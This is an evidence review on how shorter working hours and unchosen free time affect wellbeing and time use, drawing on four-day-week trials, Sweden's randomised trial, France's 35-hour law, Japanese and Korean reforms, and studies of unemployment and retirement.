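### The largest study

Wen Fan, Juliet Schor, Orla Kelly and Guolin Gu published the largest study of these trials in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries, shortly before the change and six months into it. They also surveyed 285 employees at 12 American companies that had expressed interest in a trial but did not take part. The detailed figures here come from *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, a summary of the study by Soon, a company that makes scheduling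 software.

Employees' average working week fell by 4.7 hours, from 39.0 to 34.3. Averaged by company, the cut was 5.2 hours, or about 13% instead of the advertised 20%. Hours in the comparison companies barely changed. The cut fell short of 20% partly because only 82% of the organisations offered a standard four-day week, and partly because people worked on their days off. In the British pilot, the average number of days worked fell only from 4.86 to 4.52 a week. If everyone had worked either four or five days, about half would still have done some work on the fifth. In the same pilot, 71% of employees worked fewer hours than before and 15% worked more.

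The table shows the study's four main outcomes. The effect sizes are in standard deviations and describe the change among employees in the trials.

| Outcome and scale | Trial, before | Trial, after six months | Effect size | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Job satisfaction (0–10) | 7.07 | 7.59 | 0.27 | 6.66 | 6.47 |
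| Mental health (1–5) | 2.93 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Physical health (1–5) | 3.01 | 3.29 | 0.29 | 3.06 | 3.09 |

None of the changes in the comparison group was statistically significant, and the trial employees improved significantly more on all four measures. The gap in job satisfaction is the least certain, because about a quarter of it reflects a decline in the comparison group's satisfaction.

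Sleep problems fell from 2.36 to 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to a third of employees moving down one step. Fatigue also fell, and people exercised somewhat more often. Employees rated their ability to do their job at 7.8 out of 10, up from 7.0. Statistically, lower fatigue and greater ability to work each accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between shorter hours and wellbeing, depending on the measure of wellbeing.

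Mental health improved by about 0.36 SD after subtracting the small change in the comparison group. That is close to the 0.31 SD that German recipients gained from €1,200 a month, even though these employees got no extra pay. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions about mental health and only the German recipients were chosen at random.

Twelve months after the trials began, employees were still working about five hours less than at the start. All four outcomes were still better than before, and only job satisfaction had slipped slightly. Pignon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Making It Stick*, report a similar pattern a year after the British pilot ended. Average burnout was 2.79 before the pilot, 2.28 at the end and 2.31 a year later. Life satisfaction rose from 6.63 to 7.50 out of 10 and then to 7.56. These averages cover just under 500 people who answered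 all three surveys, about a sixth of the staff who took part. People who had left their company were probably less likely to answer.

### What people did with the day off

When interviewers asked British employees what they did with the extra day, the most common answer by far was "life admin", meaning food shopping, cleaning, repairs and medical appointments. Irish employees reported the same, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Four-day work week lowers stress and improves wellbeing*.

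Most of these people would otherwise have done their laundry on a Saturday, so doing it on their day off freed up the weekend. They were not simply swapping an hour at work for an hour of laundry, which would make people worse off on Ramey's enjoyment scale. One manager at a care company said the car was washed and the garden tidied by the weekend. Owen, a surveyor with two school-age children, said he now felt less guilty about playing golf or watching a football match because the household jobs were done.

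The researchers collected time diaries in the middle of the British pilot, but asked only about each person's most recent day off. Someone who cleaned that day to keep Saturday free would therefore have reported only the cleaning. Diaries covering the whole week, before and during the trial, could show both. Lewis and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the diaries, so the best figures on time use come from a question about which activities people wanted more time for.

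| Activity | Wanted more time, before | Wanted more time, after |
|---|---|---|
| Own hobbies | 87% | 54% |
| Volunteering | 61% | 52% |
| Caring for children or grandchildren | 59% | 32% |
| Caring for elderly, disabled or ill people | 45% | 23% |
| Cooking | 30% | 15% |
| Housework | 26% | 12% |

The number of employees wanting more time for hobbies fell the most, although more than half still wanted it. The number wanting to volunteer more hardly fell, which suggests that few people had started. Employees generally did more of what they already enjoyed, such as sport, music, painting, seeing friends and watching television, and few had taken up anything new three or four months into the pilot. A year later, some people mentioned golf, yoga and part-time courses. One person used the day off to do jobs around the house for their sick father.

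Of the 294 employees who described the effects in their own words in Pignon and colleagues' study, 24% said the shorter week helped them combine work with caring for others, and 13% mentioned more time with family and friends. These shares probably understate how many employees benefited in these ways, because people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind first. Parents of young children often valued the savings on childcare, and 21% of British employees said their childcare costs had fallen. For these families, the savings were equivalent to a modest rise in income.

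Employees in the Irish trial slept an average of 7.72 hours a night, up from 7.02, and spent 36 more minutes a week on hobbies, according to the news site Silicon Republic. The reported increase in sleep looks too large, because 42 extra minutes a night is almost five hours a week, about all the time that the average employee in the study by Fan and colleagues gained. Employees who feel better rested may well overestimate how long they sleep.

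Several of the British employees interviewed did freelance jobs on the fifth day, and managers disagreed about whether this was acceptable. The head of one non-profit imagined the organisation's plumbers taking private work to earn more for their families, while a manager at an insurance firm banned second jobs because staff were supposed to come back rested. One woman who enjoyed the mental challenge of her job would have preferred to spend the fifth day in the office on her own projects.

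Employees valued a day off less when their employer could cancel it at short notice. Those at companies that only weakly guaranteed the day found it hard to book childcare, plan a trip or attend a regular class. One part-time employee who already worked four days turned down full pay under the new policy because they did not trust the company to keep the fifth day free. Across the whole British pilot, employees' sense of control over their schedules barely rose, from 3.55 to 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5. The German cash recipients, by contrast, reported a clear gain in autonomy.

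### Men and women

The British researchers found that time spent looking after children rose by 27% among men and 13% among women. Men usually spend less time on child care to begin with, so the two increases could be similar in hours. If a mother spent ten hours a week on child care and a father five, each would have added about an hour and 20 minutes. The division of housework hardly changed, and 68% of both men and women said their share was the same as before. 4 Day Week Global's *Results from world's largest 4 day week trial bring good news* is more positive, quoting the group's chief executive as saying that non-work duties appeared to be balancing out.

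Researchers also disagree about whether women's wellbeing improved more than men's. Women in the Irish trial reported larger gains in life satisfaction and sleep than men, and 4 Day Week Global says that women's experience was generally better. But Fan told Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, that the international study found no differences by gender, parental status, race or education. The international result is probably more reliable because its sample is much larger, while the Irish trial covered only 12 companies. Women and parents of school-age children were less likely to reduce their hours, but those who cut as many hours as other workers seem to have gained about as much.

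### How much people would want to be paid for it

By the end of the British pilot, 96% of employees preferred a four-day week. Lewis and colleagues asked these employees how much more pay they would want at their next job to go back to five days. About 46% would accept a rise of up to 25%, another 37% wanted more than that, and 15% said no amount would be enough. Employees received full pay for four days, so a 25% rise would pay them for a fifth at the same daily rate. Nearly half would therefore work the extra day for no more than their current daily rate.

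These answers give some indication of whether people would have paid for the time themselves, but the question was hypothetical, and people usually want more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it. The employees also knew their company was deciding whether to keep the four-day week.

### Why the gains are probably too large

Fan and colleagues write that they probably overestimated the effect. Companies volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for shorter hours, so their managers were probably more committed to staff wellbeing than most. The sample was also narrow. About 73% of employees had a degree, 82% worked remotely at least some of the time and few worked in factories or shops.

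The comparison group helps, but less than a randomly chosen one would. All 12 comparison companies were American, while about two-thirds of the trial employees lived outside North America, so anything that affected only one country could distort the results. The comparison companies had also decided not to go ahead with a trial, and a firm too busy or too badly managed to reorganise its work might also have been unlikely to see morale improve. At the start, 58% of the comparison employees answered the survey, against 80% in the trials.

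All of the outcomes are self-reported, and Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes that employees might exaggerate the benefits to keep their day off. The researchers reduced this risk by surveying staff directly and never showing employers individual answers, but staff could still assume that the overall results would influence whether the company kept the schedule. The 12-month follow-up makes it less likely that people were merely excited by a new schedule. It doesn't rule out exaggeration, because staff who wanted to keep the day off had the same reason to exaggerate after a year as after six months.

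The British answers about money suggest that some of this happened. Satisfaction with household finances rose during a cost-of-living crisis, even though pay was unchanged, and 44% of employees gave a higher score than before. Cheaper childcare and freelance income could explain part of the rise, but people who are pleased with their new schedule may also rate the rest of their lives more generously.

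Headlines can exaggerate the results further. 4 Day Week Global's *The 4 Day Week Long-Term Pilot Report*, on the American and Canadian trials, advertises a "69% reduction in employee burnout". This probably means that 69% of employees had lower burnout scores than before. In the British trial, 71% did, but the average score fell only from 2.80 to 2.34.

Fan would like companies to be assigned at random, perhaps with tax credits to persuade them to take part. It might be easier to let companies volunteer, as they do now, and draw lots to decide which ones start six months later. Every company would get its four-day week, and those still waiting would be a fair comparison for those that had started. Sleep trackers would also help, since people may overstate how long they sleep when asked.

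### Fewer hours or a better-run company

Employees who cut their own hours the most reported the biggest improvements. Fan and colleagues compared employees whose hours fell with a reference group of employees at the comparison companies and anyone else whose hours had not fallen. Among people who cut one to four hours, burnout fell by 0.10 points more than in the reference group. The difference was 0.20 points for those who cut five to seven hours and 0.27 for those who cut eight or more. The pattern disappeared when the researchers grouped companies by their average cut. Companies that cut one to four hours did about as well as those that cut eight, and all of them did better than the comparison companies.

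Hours may be what matters, and company averages may measure them poorly. In a company where the average fell by five hours, one person may have cut ten and another none. With only 141 companies in three groups, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

The other possibility is that people benefited from working for a company that had reorganised itself. Someone still working 40 hours might have had fewer pointless meetings and fewer Friday emails, and might have felt that the company cared about its staff. Dolan reports that employees of companies that reduced their hours tended to have better wellbeing, even when their own hours didn't drop much.

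The size of the effects gives some support to this second explanation. The average employee in the trials improved by 0.44 points on burnout, but even those who cut eight hours or more improved by only 0.27 points more than the reference group. Unless the statistical adjustments account for the difference, many people whose hours didn't fall must have improved too.

Changes in workload could also partly explain why employees who cut more hours felt less burnt out. If one employee gets an easier workload during the trial and another takes over a departing colleague's clients, the first will cut more hours and feel less burnt out, even if the free time has no effect. To test this, researchers could ask some companies to reorganise their work without shortening the week. If staff at those companies improved nearly as much, the day off would matter less than it seems.

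### What happened to output

The study by Fan and colleagues did not measure output. If a company's hours fell by 13%, its staff would have had to produce about 15% more per hour to keep total output the same. Most of the evidence that staff managed this comes from the organisers' reports on revenue.

In Britain, revenue rose by 1.4% over the six months among 23 companies that provided figures. Among another 24, it was 35% higher than in an earlier period, usually the same months of 2021. This larger figure is poor evidence because the economy was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, prices rose quickly in 2022, and there were no comparison companies. 4 Day Week Global reports a 15% rise in revenue in its American and Canadian trials, and six of the seven Irish companies that shared revenue figures had no decline. Fan told Dolan that the researchers had seen improvements in companies'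 performance but still needed to allow for seasonal changes and longer-term trends.

About 90% of companies in the international trials kept the shorter week afterwards. This is better evidence because companies lose money if output falls. But managers may also have kept it because it helped them recruit and because taking it away would have been unpopular. In Britain, resignations fell from 2 per 100 staff in the earlier period to 0.8 during the pilot, though the numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Companies would lose some of their advantage in recruiting and keeping staff if all their competitors offered a four-day week too.

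It is also unclear how hard people were working. In the British pilot, 62% of employees said their pace of work had increased, but on a separate measure of intensity, based on speed and tight deadlines, almost as many reported a decline as an increase. A year later, average intensity was slightly lower than before the pilot. Some of the time off seems to have come from cutting slack in the working day. One employee said interrupting a colleague had become taboo and people now chatted less in the kitchen. Managers at creative companies worried about losing the casual conversations that led to ideas. Where employees gave up leisure at work for leisure at home, their total free time grew by less than their working hours fell, though most would probably prefer to have the leisure at home.

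In *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*, Schor told Cara that switching to a four-day week would be harder for companies that have already made their work efficient without exhausting their staff, and for some manufacturers facing international competition.

### Companies that gave it up

Seventy companies signed up for the British pilot and 61 started it. A year after it ended, at least 54 still had a shorter week, which is 89% of those that started and 77% of those that signed up. Five had dropped it and two did not reply. The most common reason the other nine gave for not starting was that they weren't ready, and some may have started later.

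One of the five companies that ended the four-day week was a small consultancy where morale and efficiency had both improved. Its clients still worked five days, its managers were not fully committed, and it struggled to apply the policy fairly within a small team. Some employees felt let down when it ended. Companies that kept the policy also had problems. At a large care company, staff could take their "rest day" only when their work was finished, and employees at sites with minimum staffing levels often couldn't take it.

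More recently, Safeguard Global dropped its compulsory four-day week. Some employees had worked longer hours from Monday to Thursday to get Friday off and burned out, and others had secretly worked on Fridays, according to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026). Before a British housing association's pilot, its head had worried about a similar "underground" of people secretly catching up at weekends. Safeguard's chief executive, Bjorn Reynolds, wrote in *I tried a 4-day workweek at my company and it failed* (2026) that the experiment had failed for some employees and that a four-day week is not for everyone.

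Organisers rarely publicise trials that fail. Every organisation did well in the case studies published by 4 Day Week Global (2025), including an understaffed department that cut its overtime costs by nearly 80%. Four4All, a new project funded by the European Union, should give a more balanced picture. According to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*, it will combine data on about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers from earlier pilots, and carry out new case studies, including studies of failed experiments.

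## Shorter hours introduced by governments and laws

Companies volunteer for four-day week trials, so the results may not hold for other workplaces. Governments can avoid this problem by choosing workplaces at random, as Sweden did in 2005, or by changing the law for nearly everyone.

### Sweden's randomised trial

The Swedish National Institute of Working Life recruited 33 public workplaces, whose staff ranged from social workers and preschool carers to parking guards and call centre workers. It randomly chose some to cut full-time hours by a quarter for 18 months on full pay. One chosen workplace couldn't find enough new staff and joined the comparison group instead, but excluding it did not change the results. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of studies of shorter hours on full pay, says the cut was from roughly 39 hours a week to 29.

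The workplaces received money to hire extra staff, so employees, unlike those in most company trials, did not have to fit the same work into less time. They also signed a binding agreement not to take other paid work. Nearly all of them worked shorter days rather than fewer days. During the weeks of data collection, the average working day, including breaks, fell by an hour and 40 minutes, from 8 hours 17 minutes to 6 hours 37 minutes, compared with a fall of 8 minutes in the comparison group.

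This was the first trial of shorter hours to use time diaries. For one week before the cut, and again 9 and 18 months into it, 636 full-time employees recorded their main activity in each half hour from 6am to 1am. On workdays, paid and unpaid work together fell by 65 minutes among those with shorter hours. Paid work alone fell by about 100 minutes, so housework and care must have risen by about 35. Leisure and personal care, which included meals, rest, hobbies and seeing people, rose by 53 minutes, and much of the increase went on television, computers, reading and similar pastimes. Separate sleep diaries show 23 minutes more sleep on workdays. Roughly a third of the freed time went to housework and care, half to leisure and personal care, and a fifth to sleep, though these shares are approximate because the figures come from different diaries.

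The sleep result gives another reason to doubt the Irish company trial, in which employees reported sleeping 42 minutes more a night after a much smaller cut in hours. On days off, the Swedes slept no longer than before. They spent about 15 minutes more a day on activities such as travel, exercise and culture, but this increase fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

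Employees also became less stressed and less sleepy. On a scale from 1 to 9, women's stress on workdays fell from 3.46 to 2.84, while in the comparison group it barely changed, from 3.34 to 3.29. Stress and sleepiness also fell on days off, although the trial had not lengthened them, perhaps because people had less to recover from. The effects were small by the usual standards, but these employees already slept fairly well and reported little stress before the trial. The improvements were still present after 18 months. Men, women, parents and people without children all used the extra time in similar ways.

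The diaries recorded activities, sleep and stress, but not whether people found their days more worthwhile. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have hoped that a good result would make the shorter day permanent.

### Iceland's public sector

Iceland's trials involved more people but produced weaker evidence about their free time. Between 2015 and 2019, the national government and Reykjavik's city council cut the working week of about 2,500 workers to 35 or 36 hours without cutting their pay. Many had worked 40 hours before. The trials covered more than 1% of the country's workforce, according to Autonomy's *Going Public* (2021). The German broadcaster DW reports that participants told researchers they could now shop, clean and tidy during the week, and that many men living with women said they could do more of the cooking and cleaning. These are people's own impressions,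 and in the British company pilot the division of housework hardly changed.

Autonomy, a British think tank that favours shorter hours, called the trials an overwhelming success and reported that 86% of Iceland's workforce had since moved to shorter hours or were gaining the right to do so. That figure includes people who could ask for shorter hours but had not yet got them. A later University of Iceland survey, which gives a better idea of what happened, found that 59% had been offered shorter hours in the previous two years, according to Autonomy Institute's *On firmer ground* (2024). Neither figure means that most Icelanders work four days a week. The trials freed four or five hours a week, about the same as the company trials, but most public debate has been about a whole day off.

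### Valencia's four Mondays

In spring 2023, the Spanish city of Valencia gave its workers four three-day weekends in a row. Three of the Mondays were already public holidays, so the council only had to move one more holiday to a Monday. About 360,000 people work in the city, though not all of them got every Monday off. The council then surveyed 2,100 people. *Experiencia piloto sobre la jornada de 4 días desarrollada en València* (Ayuntamiento de València, 2023) reports how many of those with four-day weeks spent more time than usual on various activities.

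| Activity | Share who spent more time on it |
|---|---|
| Talking with friends | 72.5% |
| Watching films online | 66.6% |
| Sleeping | 64% |
| Bars and terraces | 57.4% |
| Parks and nature | 48.1% |
| Reading | 46.1% |
| Exercise | 37.7% |
| Preparing meals | 28.2% |
| Shopping for food | 16.7% |

These figures are shares of people who did more of each activity, although the report describes some of them as increases in time, such as "46.1% more" reading. Someone who read for ten extra minutes counts the same as someone who read for several extra hours, so the survey can't show how people divided the extra day between activities. It does show that far more people spent extra time with friends than spent extra time cooking. The holiday also had less healthy effects, as 24.5% of drinkers drank more and only 4.2% drank less.

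Among people who got the four-day weeks, 42% of men and 33% of women exercised more, while 37% of men and 51% of women spent more time caring for dependants. People who didn't get the four-day weeks provide a rough comparison, and 27% of them also spent more time on this care, so the shorter weeks explain only part of the increase.

People with four-day weeks rated their happiness at 8.0 out of 10, against 6.8 among the others. But the others included many waiters and hotel staff, who worked while everyone else was off, and the council did no survey before the holidays. Of those with four-day weeks, 35% said they were less stressed than usual, against 5% of the others, yet the two groups rated their stress almost the same, at 4.1 and 4.2 out of 10. Those with four-day weeks may have started out more stressed, or they may have assumed that a month of long weekends had relaxed them.

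Because the council only moved a holiday, total working hours for the year stayed the same. Four long weekends are more like a short holiday than a permanent change, and people may use extra time off differently once it becomes routine.

### France's 35-hour week

People who choose shorter hours usually do so for a reason, such as a new baby, that also changes how they spend their time. A law that shortens the week for people who did not ask for it avoids this problem. Economists call such a change a natural experiment, but they still need a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the law.

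Two French laws, passed in 1998 and 1999, cut the legal working week from 39 hours to 35 without cutting pay, starting with larger firms. A new government halted the process in 2002, and by April 2003 the shorter week had reached 58% of workers. Full-time employees on 35 hours could therefore be compared with the many others still on 39 or more.

Pailhé, Solaz and Souletie, in *How Do Men and Women Use Extra Time*, compared about 1,300 people from each group who took part in a national time diary survey in 2009 and 2010. They matched people of the same sex who had similar ages, families, education, wages and employers. The table shows how many more or fewer minutes a day the 35-hour employees spent on each activity, averaged over the whole week. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

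| Activity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −34* | −42* |
| Leisure | +21* | +28* |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | −1 | +1 |
| Housework, repairs and shopping | +2 | +12* |
| Childcare | +5 | +3 |

Men and women both spent about two-thirds of the freed time on leisure and almost none on sleep. Men spent 12 more minutes a day on repairs and gardening, while women added a few minutes of routine childcare, such as washing and feeding children. On weekdays, women also spent 41 fewer minutes doing two things at once, which could matter as much to them as extra leisure.

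Pailhé and colleagues conclude that free time reinforced traditional gender roles. Their evidence is good for repairs and gardening but weak for childcare, because the difference between women's five extra minutes and men's three could easily be due to chance.

Some of men's extra weekday housework may also have been moved from the weekend. On weekdays, men on 35 hours did 19 minutes more housework than other men, but at weekends they did 15 minutes less, though the weekend difference could be due to chance. Pailhé and colleagues repeated the comparison with only people who had worked for the same firm since before the reform was complete. Those men did 29 minutes more housework on weekdays but only one minute more a day over the whole week. That sample is much smaller, but the pattern is similar among British employees, who did chores on their day off to free the weekend. The pattern also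 suggests that the Swedish figure of a third for housework and care, which covers only workdays, may be too high for the whole week.

Matching can only allow for differences that the survey recorded. People who care a lot about leisure might have sought out firms with a 35-hour week, although similar shares of the two groups had changed employers since the reform (46% and 49%). The survey took place at least seven years after the change, so it is better evidence about settled habits than any of the trials.

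### Japan and South Korea

Japan cut its standard week in steps, from 48 hours before 1988 to 40 by 1997. South Korea cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 between 2004 and 2008, starting with the largest firms. Employers could still ask for longer hours but had to pay overtime for them. Both countries ran large diary surveys within a few years before and after the change, so researchers could compare how people spent their time in each period.

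*Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2011) covers people aged 15 or over, with or without a job, before and after Japan and South Korea shortened the legal workweek. It counts commuting and studying as work. In both countries, the average person worked 37 minutes a day less after the reforms, with the largest falls on Saturdays. Adjusting for changes in the population's age and education roughly halved the estimate, to about 18 minutes a day, or two hours a week.

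All of the freed time went to leisure and personal care, which includes sleep and meals. Home production did not rise on average, but this varied between people, because someone who got Saturdays off and took over the cooking would have left others at home with less to do.

A recession could also reduce working hours. This is unlikely to explain the shorter hours in South Korea, where unemployment fell from 6.3% in 1999 to 3.6% in 2009, which should have raised average hours. Japan is less clear, because unemployment rose from 2.8% in 1986 to 5.0% in 2001. But two more people in every hundred without a job would lower the average by only a few minutes a day.

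Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2012), in *A Gift of Time*, tried to isolate the workers whose hours were cut by legal reforms in Japan and South Korea. They grouped workers by age, sex and education, and identified the groups most likely to have worked just above the new limit before each reform. These groups' use of time changed most, as expected if the law freed time, and the change was mainly on Saturdays. In Japan, most of the time freed on Saturdays became leisure and only about a tenth became home production. In South Korea, home production rose throughout the week.

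The size of the Korean estimate is hard to believe. Work fell by 150 minutes a week for each ten-point rise in the chance of being affected, which implies that someone certain to be affected worked 25 hours less, although the law cut the standard week by only four hours. Other changes must have affected the same groups, such as a shift in the kinds of jobs they did, and these could also have changed how much housework they did. The equivalent Japanese estimate is a plausible 4.7 hours, so the Japanese evidence on how people divided their freed time is more credible.

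### Time off together

A day off may be worth more if others have it too, because many of the things people most want to do with free time need company. This could also explain why people don't negotiate shorter weeks for themselves. An employee who asks alone gives up pay for a day by themselves, and may look less committed than colleagues who work full hours. Both drawbacks are smaller if everybody cuts back at once. Lee and colleagues accept that the Japanese and Korean laws may have worked this way, by letting people have the shorter hours they already wanted but could not arrange individually.

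The Valencian survey fits this idea, since talking with friends was the most common use of the extra time in the table. But recipients in the German cash trial also spent more time with friends, even though those friends had received nothing. Measuring how much a shared day off adds would have required a comparison group in the Valencian survey whose four days off fell on different dates.

When French wives moved to a 35-hour week, their husbands cut their own work by between half an hour and an hour a week, even if the law had not changed the husbands' hours. They did this by working less beyond their usual hours, without renegotiating their contracts. Wives did not cut their hours when their husbands' weeks became shorter. The men may have valued time at home more when their wives were there, or some of them may have come home earlier to help with the children.

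Kawaguchi and colleagues looked for a similar response in Japan and South Korea, using diaries that all the adults in a household filled in for the same day. They found only slight evidence that couples shared the freed time, and one partner's unpaid work and leisure changed little when the other worked fewer hours. Shared time may therefore matter less to couples than the theory suggests, though partners who are both at home on Saturday could enjoy the day more without changing what they do.

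Giving everyone the same day off also causes problems. Only 1.6% of the hospitality and tourism workers in the Valencian survey had the four-day weeks, because other people wanted to go out on their days off. When asked about disadvantages, 11.7% of respondents mentioned closed shops, and health managers thought the holidays had overloaded emergency departments. Staggering days off avoids these problems but gives people less time off together. Employers that stagger days off could test how much this matters by randomly choosing which staff get the same day off as their partner or closest friends, then comparing the two groups' diaries and moods.

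### What else the laws changed

A law that shortens the workweek can also change how much people earn, how hard they work and who has a job. Any of these could affect people's free time and wellbeing, so changes that follow the law may not be due to shorter hours alone.

The French 35-hour reform is the clearest case of a law that changed more than hours. It also restructured labour law, according to Askenazy in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*. Firms could now count hours over the year, for example by asking for 39 hours in some weeks and 30 in others. Monthly pay didn't fall, but wages grew more slowly at firms that adopted the shorter week. Pailhé and colleagues left out people on annual schedules, which did not change the results. To account for the slower wage growth, they matched people on their current wages. This only partly solves the problem, because it would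 match someone whose pay the reform had held back with someone who would have earned less even without it.

In South Korea, the law raised some people's pay without shortening their hours. The extra pay for the first four hours of overtime fell from 50% to 25%, to make the change cheaper for employers, but somebody who kept working 44 hours at the same hourly rate would now earn overtime on four of them, a pay rise of about 2%. In Valencia, some home carers, most of them women, were paid by the hour and lost income when their visits were cancelled.

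Employees may also have to work faster. People with four-day weeks in Valencia gave an average score of 7 out of 10 to the statement that the pace of work had increased. The Autonomy Institute recommends hiring more staff in Iceland's health, social and education services to ease workloads, which suggests that shorter hours have been harder to manage in jobs where someone always has to be present.

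The French government hoped that shorter hours would create jobs, and whether they did is still disputed. If they did, some previously unemployed people lost free time while others gained it. This is less of a problem for the Japanese and Korean population averages, which include people who found or lost work and still show a fall in working time.

The Swedish trial best answers the whole objection because pay stayed the same and extra staff covered the missing hours. Participants slept better, felt less stressed, and spent more of the freed time on leisure and personal care than on housework. So these effects don't depend on the other things that laws change. But the trial was expensive because the government paid for both the time off and the replacements. A country that cut everyone's hours by a quarter would have to find that money or those workers, and people might enjoy their free time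 less if their taxes rose or their pay stopped growing.

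## Free time that people did not choose

Most people in the trials so far gained a few hours a week and kept their jobs, whereas someone who loses a full-time job gains about 40 hours a week without choosing to.

The best-known study of unchosen free time was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory closed in the Great Depression, leaving most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the results in *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal", 1933). They counted library loans and club members, collected time sheets, and timed how fast people walked down the main street.

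Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Political and cultural clubs lost members, while clubs that offered a material benefit, such as insurance, kept more of theirs. The researchers thought that unemployment had taken away the structure of people's days, and with it their drive to use the time. Men struggled to say on their time sheets what they had done all morning. Women still had households to run, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed, but many wanted their jobs back. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one former factory worker as saying that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

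The village was also very poor. The researchers classed families as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult and apathetic ones about 19, so some of the apathy may have come from hunger and worry. The study also had no comparison group, as Kasy and Lehner (2025) note in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, so it can't show how much library use would have fallen in a poor village that still had its factory.

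### What a job supplies besides pay

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. People take a job for the money, but it also gives them five things they may not notice until they lose them: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a purpose shared with others, status, and regular activity. On this view, unemployed people would suffer even if somebody replaced their wages.

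The psychologist David Fryer disagreed, arguing that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money can't plan their lives or act on their plans. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes that both accounts are partly right. It describes a study of unemployed Australians in which financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and activity did not. That study surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out that unhappiness made their days seem shapeless.

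### How the lost hours are spent

In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis used time diaries to compare American states where work fell a lot after 2007 with states where it fell less. People spent roughly 30% of the lost working hours on home production and about 50% on leisure, mostly sleep and television. The rest went mainly to child care, education and health, with a few per cent at most going to job search.

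Leisure takes up a smaller share of the freed time than the two-thirds it took up for French employees on a 35-hour week, and home production takes up a larger share. People who lose their wages have good reason to cook and repair things themselves. But these figures are state averages, which include people who kept a job with shorter hours.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported in 2016 that American men aged 25 to 54 who had no job and were not looking for one watched about five and a half hours of television a day, more than twice the average for men of that age. But many of these men are unwell. The economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half took pain medication on a typical day, so their days are poor evidence of what healthy people would do with the same hours.

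Unemployed people do not generally see less of their friends. Chan and colleagues report that in Europe unemployed people are sometimes more likely than employed people to be highly sociable. They take part less in clubs and in outings that cost money, but this seems to be mostly because of poverty. That casts some doubt on the idea that the Marienthal clubs emptied because their members had lost their drive, since some may have been unable to pay the subscription.

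### Good days and an unsatisfactory life

Unemployed people report much lower life satisfaction than employed people, but some studies find that their average mood over a day is about the same. This is because work is one of the less enjoyable parts of most people's day. Suppose an employed woman spends eight waking hours at work, which she rates 5 out of 10, and eight on other things, which she rates 7. Her day averages 6. If she loses her job, she spends all sixteen hours on other things, and if worry lowers her rating of them to 6, her day still averages 6.

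This is the opposite of what Keynes's worry would suggest about mood, but roughly what it would suggest about purpose. A study of unemployed people that measured only mood could therefore miss most of the harm, which can be severe. In Denmark, which has generous benefits, Chan and colleagues found that workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die that year than similar workers, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Job losses caused by illness are unlikely to explain the difference, because a closure puts healthy and unhealthy workers alike out of work.

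### Retirement

Retired people have as much free time as unemployed people and seem much happier with it. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that Chan and colleagues describe followed people through retirement and found that about 70% had little change in wellbeing, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% steadily improved. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring, which probably left out some of those who did worst.

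Retirees use part of their free time to replace things they used to buy. Aguiar and Hurst found in *Consumption versus Expenditure* (2005) that after retiring, Americans spent 17% less money on food and 53% more time shopping and cooking, but ate about as well as before.

In meta-analyses, retirement is associated with a small loss of purpose, though people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain some. Early retirement also appears to weaken memory and other mental abilities. The evidence for this is fairly good because countries set different pension ages, which push people out of work for reasons unrelated to their health.

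Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to retire by illness, redundancy or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for health and income. But adjusting for health is difficult when illness is one of the main reasons people are forced to retire. People who are miserable in retirement may also be more likely to remember it as forced. A better test would use firms with a compulsory retirement age and compare healthy employees who said beforehand that they wanted to stay with those who said they wanted to leave.

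A study of mothers also found that those who were at home but wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including mothers who worked for the money and would rather have been at home.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020, the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage agreed by unions and employers, and participants could work part-time if they needed to.

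Kasy and Lehner paired the 62 people who were eligible at the start by age, sex, education, health and work history, then drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start training in October 2020 and which in February 2021. A survey in February compared people who had been in their jobs for about two months with people still waiting for theirs.

People with jobs had a monthly income of €1,280, against €888 for those still waiting for one. They scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58. That gap is large, but only 42 people answered, and its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.3. The jobs had no clear effect on anxiety or depression. Everyone offered a job accepted, although they could have refused and kept their benefits.

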